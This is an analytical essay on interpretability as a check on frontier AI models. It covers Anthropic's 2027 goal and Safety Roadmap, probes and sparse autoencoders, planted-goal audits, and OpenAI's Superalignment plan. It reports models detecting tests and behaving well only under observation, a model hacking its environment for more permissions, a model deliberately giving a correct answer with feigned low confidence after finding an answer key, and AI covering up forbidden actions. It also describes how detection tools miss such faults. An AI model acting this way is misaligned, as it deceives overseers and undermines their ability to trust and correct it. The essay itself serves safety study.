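Other passages count against the central-bet reading. Amodei wrote that the race "is not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance improves the ability to diagnose models and so raises the chance that powerful AI goes well. He meant the scan to work alongside training methods, and said interpretability was not Anthropic's only tool for reducing risk. This agrees with the portfolio approach Anthropic had adopted in 2023. Even the "unacceptable" passage sets a lower standard than it first appears to. It objects to people being totally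 ignorant of how a model works, so understanding a tenth of the model would meet the standard.

The point that interpretability is not all-or-nothing holds for research, but less well for release decisions. A tool that finds 60% of hidden flaws is better than one that finds 30%, and a lab can learn a great deal from either. But a lab must either release a model or hold it back. If its case for release is that researchers scanned for hidden aims and found none, a tool that misses 40% of them may be too weak to support that case, even if it has improved a lot.

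Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected to giving the method this role at all. His essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* describes it as a valuable part of a portfolio, but not "the one true path" to detecting deception. He thinks people who disagree hold black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs and written reasoning, to a stricter standard than interpretability. If he is right, more staff and money would not have put the 2027 goal within reach, and a lab should combine several imperfect checks instead.

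The plan in Amodei's essay depended on interpretability more for some risks than for others. Without it, Anthropic could still filter a model's outputs and search for jailbreaks by trial and error, as it was already doing. Those defences are imperfect but do not require seeing inside the model. Against a model that hides its aims from testers, Anthropic would have only behavioural methods, which Amodei had called unreliable for this purpose. The 2027 goal was therefore a central bet against hidden deception and a useful addition for other risks. Anthropic's 2023 description of interpretability as its best bet in harder scenarios fits this reading.

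Amodei also did not say in the essay what Anthropic would do if it missed the date. He was "very concerned" about deploying powerful systems without better interpretability, but he did not commit the company to delaying them. He proposed more research by everyone, disclosure rules, and export controls that might provide more time.

### The goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

In 2026, Anthropic set a different goal involving interpretability, with a nearer date. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy that it hopes will push its departments to coordinate. *Previous goals*, the archive of that list, includes the alignment goal that Anthropic set on 19 February with a target date of 1 October. Under this goal, Anthropic would keep the public constitution for its Claude models in step with the version it trains on,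 check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and assess the models for misalignment using interpretability along with other techniques.

Interpretability was to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This standard is much lower than detecting most problems, because a single discovery that behavioural tests had missed might meet it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a discovery from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the paper's tool revealed that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. This result shows that the tool adds information, but not what share of the model's problems it would find.

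Anthropic had "high confidence" in achieving the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. One reason for the lower confidence was that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the period before its first release. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to inform that release, because results that arrive after launch can justify withdrawing the model but cannot prevent what it has already done.

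On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported its results and retired the goal.

| Part of the goal | Confidence in February | Result reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a sample of training data against the constitution | Moderate | Done at first, then dropped as a routine |
| Assess models without interpretability | High | Done, with adherence to the constitution reported for all assessed models |
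| Use interpretability to add signal | Moderate | Interpretability evidence in all recent system cards, the reports published with new models |
| Test the alignment arguments thoroughly | Apparently high | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic dropped the routine check of training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A later repeat also found nothing. Ending a redundant check is reasonable, but this one covered only glaring conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence that there were no subtler ones.

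Anthropic fell short most clearly in testing the alignment arguments, which would probably have involved deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the assessment caught them. Such exercises are the closest Anthropic has to a measurement of its 2027 goal, because they show how often the methods miss a known flaw. The company ran some of them and published the findings, but did not explain why it ran fewer than planned.

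It is harder to judge whether the interpretability part succeeded. Anthropic called interpretability an important part of its assessments, and its system cards show that it uses the method regularly. But the standard the company had set was how often interpretability revealed something the behavioural tests had missed, and the retirement notice has no figure for that.

Anthropic has set measurable goals for other work. Another goal on the Roadmap was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. The company compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of its biological-weapons filters. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early. Anthropic has not published an equivalent goal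 for interpretability, such as finding 90% of the flaws that an independent team plants in a frontier model, with few false alarms and before the release date.

Anthropic did not replace the retired goal with another dated one, and said it would spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. In the meantime, it kept only the plan to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own. The nearest substitute is a company-wide goal for 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, including by AI models. This system could catch a model that acts badly inside the company, but it does not require anyone to understand the model's internal computations.

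Anthropic has said that it will strive not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. It is unclear from the October notice whether it kept to this. Most of the work had gone ahead, and the data check ended because it was unproductive, not because it was too hard. But Anthropic retired the dated goal for systematic alignment audits a few months before it might need them, since it thinks its AI could plausibly fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It still expects to be running the audits consistently by then.

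### The change of priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun studying models at other levels of abstraction, which need not involve tracing every component.

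The reasons are mostly that Anthropic needs interpretability now, to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect future models. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

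Lindsey also expects black-box methods to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity, more urgent.

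Researchers' disappointment with attempts to map models completely may have made the change easier across the field. *The Story So Far*, a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

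Anthropic has not entirely given up the older ambition of reading a neural network as one reads a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson were still pursuing it in August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They worked on a model with a single layer, so the research is still far from the models Anthropic sells.

The old agenda might also have more promise than its critics think. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire announced that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that several people at OpenAI compared this to the great moments of the field, while interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. He thought the work was important but did not show that interpretability would soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, Anthropic has reduced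 its emphasis on understanding models fully just as that was becoming more feasible.

The December update is best read as adapting the bet, because Amodei's 2027 goal was to detect problems, which never required a full account of how a model works. A team that builds monitors for hidden misbehaviour may get closer to that goal than one that spends the same year cataloguing circuits. But part of Amodei's confidence in April 2025 came from circuit results, so his forecast of success within 5–10 years was partly about an agenda the team has since moved away from. The new approach needs its own evidence that it will keep working on much more capable models.

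Anthropic has narrowed its public promise about interpretability. It first aimed to detect most problems by 2027, then to add some signal by October 2026, and its Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal for interpretability. But its reliance on the method has grown, because Lindsey expects the black-box checks that would have to replace interpretability to deteriorate.

The new priorities also make Amodei's warning about the test set more pressing. If the team uses its tools to catch misbehaviour in training, and other staff then change the training until the warnings stop, the tools become a less independent final check. Anthropic could reserve some tools for release decisions, but engineers would then have to fix models without some good diagnostic information.

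Even the shorter agenda may be too slow. Medium-term projects that pay off 6 to 18 months after December 2026 will arrive between June 2027 and June 2028. Anthropic estimates that AI could be able to automate top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the quickest of these projects could come several months too late to check the first such system.

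## How reliably can interpretability find problems in models now?

By late 2026, interpretability tools had exposed several problems in frontier models that behavioural tests had missed. Anthropic's 2027 goal requires the tools to find most problems, but nobody has shown that they do. The evidence comes partly from tests with planted faults and partly from audits of real models, where researchers have no known answer to check the results against.

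### Three ways to look inside a model

Suppose an assistant that helps people choose a laptop has a hidden goal of selling laptops made by a company called Quillon. As the assistant works on a question, each of its artificial neurons takes a numerical value, called its activation. A real model has many thousands of neurons, but three are enough for this example.

A linear probe tests for one property that researchers choose. They collect answers known to be biased towards Quillon and answers known to be honest, and average the activations in each group. Say the averages are (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) for the biased answers and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) for the honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the biased one gives a direction, (0.8, 0, 0.4). To score a new answer, the researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. An answer with activations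 (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) scores 0.88. The average biased answer scores 1.00 and the average honest one 0.20, so a threshold halfway between them, at 0.60, flags the new answer as biased.

Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model generates. But researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already suspect the bias they are looking for. If all their biased examples mentioned price, the probe might also be detecting mentions of price.

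A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of features from the model's activations on ordinary text. Each feature has a direction d, and the autoencoder rewrites any set of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f is the strength of each feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features. In the example, (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) equals 1.0 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) plus 0.5 × (0, 1, 0). Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and label it. The first feature might respond to reasons for favouring Quillon, which nobody had thought to look for, and the second to laptops. If the autoencoder never learned the Quillon feature, the bias is scattered across other features or left in the sum's error.

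A circuit trace tests whether a feature affects the model's output. Researchers estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's choice of words. Suppose the word "Quillon" gets a score of 3.0, the best rival gets 1.5, and the Quillon feature accounts for 2.3 of the 3.0. The researchers suppress that feature and run the model again. If Quillon's score drops to 0.7 and the assistant recommends the rival, a hidden preference was driving it to recommend Quillon.

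Each trace explains only a single answer. If an assistant promotes Quillon just to business customers, researchers might find nothing unusual when they examine its answer to a student's question, whichever of the tools they use.

Researchers usually trace a model's circuits through an autoencoder's features, so the traces inherit the autoencoder's errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a model's own neurons describe its computations just as sparsely as those features do, and traced circuits on the neurons directly.

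### Searching for a planted goal

The red-team exercise that Amodei described was a real version of the laptop example. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the AI systems that grade answers rate highly, even when they do so by mistake. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed to find it; they could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

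The exercise showed that auditors can discover a goal that nobody has told them about. All four teams examined the same model with the same fault, so the result does not establish a detection rate of 75%. The successful teams also had the training data, so the exercise does not isolate the value of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind praise the work but point out that a small part of that data consisted of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the goal. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

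### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it was being tested?

The most useful result on a real model so far came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

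Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract while the model runs, rather than measure as they would with a probe. The team derived a direction for "this is a test" from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Behavioural tests alone had given a falsely reassuring answer, and a white-box method corrected it in time for the audit. But the model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, if the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers saw. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

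The method worked because the researchers already knew which concept to suppress. It was also very simple, yet sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that researchers should judge their methods by how well they do on concrete safety tasks.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A probe indicated that the model recognised tests between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing this awareness made the model somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions from the operators who deploy it and to assist with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The small effect on those three behaviours is reassuring only if the suppression worked well, and the experiment could not show whether it had removed nearly all of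 the awareness or hardly any. Anthropic also wrote tests that were harder to recognise, which avoids this problem.

### What audits of newer models have found

The Mythos Preview audit also used sparse autoencoders to study the model's overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Researchers found that features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active during these actions. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive, apparently because the same features were also part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The features' labels were reasonable, but they weren't enough for the researchers to predict how the features affected the model's behavior.

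Audits that use autoencoders usually begin with a problem that someone has already noticed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that its researchers typically find a transcript of worrying behaviour, identify the important features in it, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts. This process may miss a problem that never produces a suspicious transcript.

The volume of data is another obstacle. If 50 features are active on each token (a word or piece of a word), a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over the whole reply before applying the autoencoder, which leaves only 50. They tested this on a small open model and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time.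 But when it had to use the features to pick the right reply out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging suits broad tendencies, but it could easily hide a dangerous thought that lasted for three tokens.

Newer methods describe activations in plain English. One is the activation verbalizer, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and report what they contain. During one test, Mythos Preview accidentally came across the answer key. The verbalizer's output indicated that Mythos Preview planned to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model then did so. An auditor reading only the answer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

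The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 include a check on their own descriptions. One model turns the activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the first model may describe things that the activations do not contain. No one can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description, either. The descriptions are therefore best treated as leads, which an auditor can test by other means. If a description omits an alarming thought, though, the auditor has no lead to follow.

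A method called the Jacobian lens makes some readings easier to verify. It calculates which internal directions make a model more likely to say a particular word later. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "China", the answer changed to China's currency, which is good evidence that the reading was correct. The lens can only detect concepts that the model is in a position to put into words, so it misses some of the model's processing.

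### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

If sparse autoencoders recover a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by building detectors for harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, using a 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

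An ordinary linear probe coped better with the unfamiliar examples than detectors built from a few autoencoder features. The team had expected the reverse, because detectors with so few features would have less chance to pick up irrelevant details. The linear probe was almost perfect, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Detectors based on a single feature could not fit the training examples, and those with about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

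Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The figure for a real model could be quite different, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the model's true features.

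These results are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find hidden goals than against using them to detect harmful requests. People can label thousands of harmful requests to train a probe. They have few confirmed examples of a frontier model secretly pursuing its own aims, and a probe trained on staged deception may not detect real deception. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find problems that nobody has anticipated, and the DeepMind team did find one that way. A feature for question marks separated their harmless examples from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without the autoencoder, the team might have trained a probe that detected punctuation instead of harmful requests. Probes are accurate when they have enough examples, but researchers looking for hidden goals mostly lack them, and autoencoders miss a great deal.

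### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

Interpretability researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition: a model has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. Nick Cammarata, who helped to establish this view, rejected it in an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, arguing that most neurons have one main job that researchers had failed to recognise.

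Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V-shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses, and on some Bengali. When the addresses were decoded and the Bengali was translated, they also contained "pr" words.

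Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, as two "poles". Mowshowitz quotes him as estimating that in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he worked on at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates, based on a random sample of 500, that about 70% of that model's neurons have one main meaning.

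The old and new figures measure different things. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the 1.7% as the 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. An explanation such as "detects V-shapes" might correctly describe a neuron's main function but still predict its activity poorly. The rise from 1.7% therefore reflects both better tools and an easier standard.

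Nanda's related objection is that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

His other objection, that labelling every neuron would not reveal what neurons do in combination, is more relevant to finding faults. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. In a model with a million poles, an unexplained 3% would be 30,000 poles, and there would be about 500 billion possible pairs.

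Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers explain narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than isolating something vague like "deception". The newsletter essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that AI agents could do much of the mapping. The idea is plausible and important, but Cammarata calls his audit preliminary, and it measures how many neurons people can label rather than how many faults they can find. A convincing next step would be to test whether such a map helps a team find a goal deliberately planted in a model.

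### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, Nanda had argued more broadly that neither interpretability nor testing models from the outside, as researchers now pursue them, will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He used to believe that only interpretability can tell us whether to trust an AI, because a deceptive AI can easily fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its own internal processing. He came to think that looking inside a model has problems as deep as those of testing it from the outside.

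He starts from the premise that the tools describe only part of what a model computes and that researchers sometimes misread what they find. Later results on sparse autoencoders support this. He adds that progress is hard to measure because researchers have no known correct explanation of a real model to check their findings against, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

Nanda also thinks that models contain a long tail of half-learned habits and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that a capacity for deception would be in the cleaner structure, but he cannot be sure. If Cammarata is right, models contain fewer of these habits and special cases than Nanda thinks.

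Another premise is less true now than it was in 2025, when most of the best results came from toy models or from language models that were already out of date. Anthropic now applies several of these tools to its newest models before release, though its understanding of them is far from complete. Nanda thought the problem of scale was solvable and worried more that a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools could not read.

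The most important premise is that the absence of deception is very hard to prove. One well-supported discovery is enough to show that a model is deceptive, but showing that it isn't means ruling out deception everywhere in the network, and nobody knows whether that requires understanding 90% of it or 99.99%. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and thinks we learn little from a failed search.

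How much a clean result should reassure a lab depends on the tool's detection rate. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned, and it has a tool that catches 60% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that chance to about 4%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch about 99% of misaligned models.

Anthropic could meet its goal even if Nanda is right that nobody should rely on the result. The goal is to detect "most" problems, which is a much lower standard than 99.9%, and it does not mention superintelligence, which Nanda was writing about. His argument is also partly a forecast about research, and he has little confidence in that part. He says he cannot predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI researchers worked on the problem, for example by inspecting every feature in detail.

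### Should researchers aim for useful tools or full understanding?

After interviewing Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda's team has accordingly given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. Its "pragmatic" method starts with an intermediate safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. The researchers then choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first. They also explore without a fixed goal, but aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could prove their insight wrong.

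Nanda and colleagues began working this way because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, without knowing how accurate the reconstructions had to be to make autoencoders useful. They say they learned far more once they compared autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks.

The main objection is that this approach would have ruled out many great discoveries. One researcher who replied to the announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes the objection might be right and says its members disagree about it. The team wants part of the field to continue with basic science, but expects too many researchers to choose that work anyway because they enjoy it.

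Critics also worry that if projects in a pragmatic programme continue only when they beat simple methods on a chosen task, researchers will drop work that taught them something about the model but did not improve the score. A good score can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss strategic deception.

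Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from present ones. He also thinks that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had trained from scratch to be easy to read. He acknowledges that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

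A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argues that answering one question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole model, because hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate the answer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps and proposes training AI assistants that specialise in interpreting other models.

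The pragmatic approach has the stronger case for a goal due in 2027. Nearly all useful findings about frontier models so far have come from partial understanding, while Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. His argument is stronger for the years after 2027, when labs will need to know whether they can still trust tools that worked on earlier models.

### Estimating the faults that nobody finds

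However well interpretability tools detect planted faults, researchers can't infer from this what share of natural faults the tools miss. Suppose the tools catch 90% of planted faults. If half of a model's natural faults resemble the planted ones, and the tools catch only 10% of the rest, they catch 50% of natural faults overall. Researchers can measure the 90%, but they have no direct way to learn what share of natural faults resemble the planted ones or how many of the rest the tools catch.

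One partial solution is to estimate the number of missed faults with a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch and mark some, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Auditors could treat the faults found by two methods as the two catches. Suppose they find 20 faults with interpretability and 15 with behavioural tests, and 10 appear on both lists. Interpretability found two-thirds of the faults that the behavioural tests found. If it also found two-thirds of all faults, there are 30 in total, and the two methods together have missed 5.

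This works only if the two methods' blind spots don't overlap. If the model had 10 more faults that neither method could detect, the auditors would get the same counts and still estimate 30 faults when there were 40. A model that is good at concealing an aim from testers might well have such faults, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

When a released model misbehaves in a new way, the lab can also rerun the tools as they were at release and check whether they would have given a warning. Doing this over many incidents would produce a detection rate for natural faults, though only for those that eventually became visible.

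### What would a test of the 2027 goal need?

Anthropic's 2025 exercise covered only one fault, but a fair test would need many faults in many models. If a tool's true detection rate is d, the chance that it finds all of n independent faults is dⁿ. Finding 5 out of 5 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 50%, which is just enough to count as "most". Showing that it is above 90% takes 29 out of 29, and showing Nanda's 99.9% would take about 3,000 without a miss.

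The faults would also have to differ in origin and severity. Some should come from ordinary training that went wrong, because these are closest to natural faults, and some should be in models trained to evade the tools. The organisers should report results for dangerous hidden aims separately. To measure false alarms, they should include models with no planted fault, without telling the auditors which ones they are.

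To measure what interpretability adds, the organisers would give one group of auditors every tool and a comparable group everything except access to the model's internals. Neither group should see documents that give away the planted fault. Both would audit models as large as the lab's newest, in the time the lab normally allows between finishing a model and releasing it.

An independent team should plant the faults, and the lab should publish the pass mark beforehand, including the number of false alarms it will accept. A test on this scale would be expensive because it needs dozens of altered frontier models and skilled auditors for each. Automated auditing could lower the cost considerably. Anthropic's jailbreak comparison is a precedent for testing an automated system against a clear standard.

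## Are the labs betting that AI will do the alignment research?

In 2023, OpenAI openly bet that an AI system would work out how to align superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. The approach continued, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using AI heavily in their research. For aligning today's models, AI mostly speeds up work that people could do themselves, but for aligning models much more capable than people, relying on AI is close to being a central bet.

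### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who is now at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that existing training methods depend on people judging a model's behavior, which they will not be able to do reliably for models much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it with vast computing power, and use it to align more capable systems.

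OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet". The team planned to use a small portfolio of methods. It would train the automated researcher using scalable oversight, search the researcher's behaviour and internals for problems, and test the whole process on models it had deliberately misaligned. OpenAI expected other teams to contribute too, but its announcement describes no second route to aligning superintelligence.

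OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years, which covered only the compute it had by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing capacity had doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity would have been only 2.5% of its capacity in the fourth year, and 5% would have been about 0.6%.

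Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. On the loosest reading of the promise, the team could expect only 1–2% for three years, so outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI was breaking its promise while the team existed.

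In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, responded by describing an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for future ones.

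The closest thing to a fallback in the 2023 announcement is a footnote in which OpenAI hoped that, if it did not have very high confidence in its solutions, its findings would let it and others "plan appropriately". OpenAI didn't say there who would plan, or whether it would delay a model in the meantime. The programme ended because the lab stopped supporting it, long before anyone could tell whether the research would work.

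### How AI would align its successors

Suppose a lab has a model, A, that is about as good at research as its staff, and wants to build a more capable model, B. The lab first aligns A well enough to trust its research. It then runs thousands of copies of A, which propose ways of training and testing B, carry out experiments and write up the results. People check the results, with help from other models. The lab aligns B using whatever passes, and B then does the alignment research for its successor, C.

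Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out a version of this plan. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he was giving his own view and said most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. In the plan's middle stage, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI can replace people in jobs they can do remotely, including AI research, but is not yet dramatically superhuman. People can still roughly follow what it does.

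Bowman thinks A's alignment doesn't have to be perfect, because the lab would not trust A with its most important decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. Monitoring and other outside safeguards would limit the harm A could do even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic's later "bumpers" proposal, which relies on several overlapping checks to catch and correct a misaligned early model, follows the same reasoning.

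Bowman set a much higher standard for the next stage. He wrote that before building a system that could quickly defeat its safeguards, the lab must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or a nearly equivalent problem such as corrigibility, which means getting a model to accept correction and shutdown. He expected automated researchers to do most of this work. He also warned that the middle stage might end abruptly if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

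Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how to use untrusted AI safely, replied that Bowman had named no concrete candidates for a perfect solution. Greenblatt knew of few plausible ones and expected each to fail. He would instead aim for AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough that people could defer to it on questions they couldn't check. The lab would then use that AI to gain time, ideally more than three years, before anyone had to build something much smarter. This plan doesn't need a perfect method, but it requires more of the AI, which would have to try hard and honestly even when nobody could tell whether it had.

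Repeating the process also compounds its risks. If each model has an independent 95% chance of producing a well-aligned successor, the chance that ten generations in a row go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. A lab that notices a failure can go back to the previous model and try again, which improves these odds. But if a misaligned model helps check its successor, one unnoticed failure makes the next more likely.

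### Where it can go wrong

The plan looks circular, because the lab needs an aligned model, A, to learn how to align models. It can work only if A is easier to align than later models. That is plausible, since people can still understand much of A's work and restrict what it can access. But a misaligned A could subtly undermine the plan by doing excellent work on making models more capable and mediocre work on alignment, and the lab might conclude that alignment was simply harder.

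An honest A can also mislead the lab if nobody can check its work properly. Alignment research often produces arguments about how a future model will behave, which people cannot test until the model exists. A thousand copies of A might all make the same subtle mistake, and their thousand agreeing papers would then be little better evidence than one paper, despite looking much stronger.

The last danger is that AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose that a type of research would take T years at the old pace, that AI can do a fraction f of the work, and that it does this part s times as fast as people. If the steps follow one another, the research now takes

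T × ((1 − f) + f/s)

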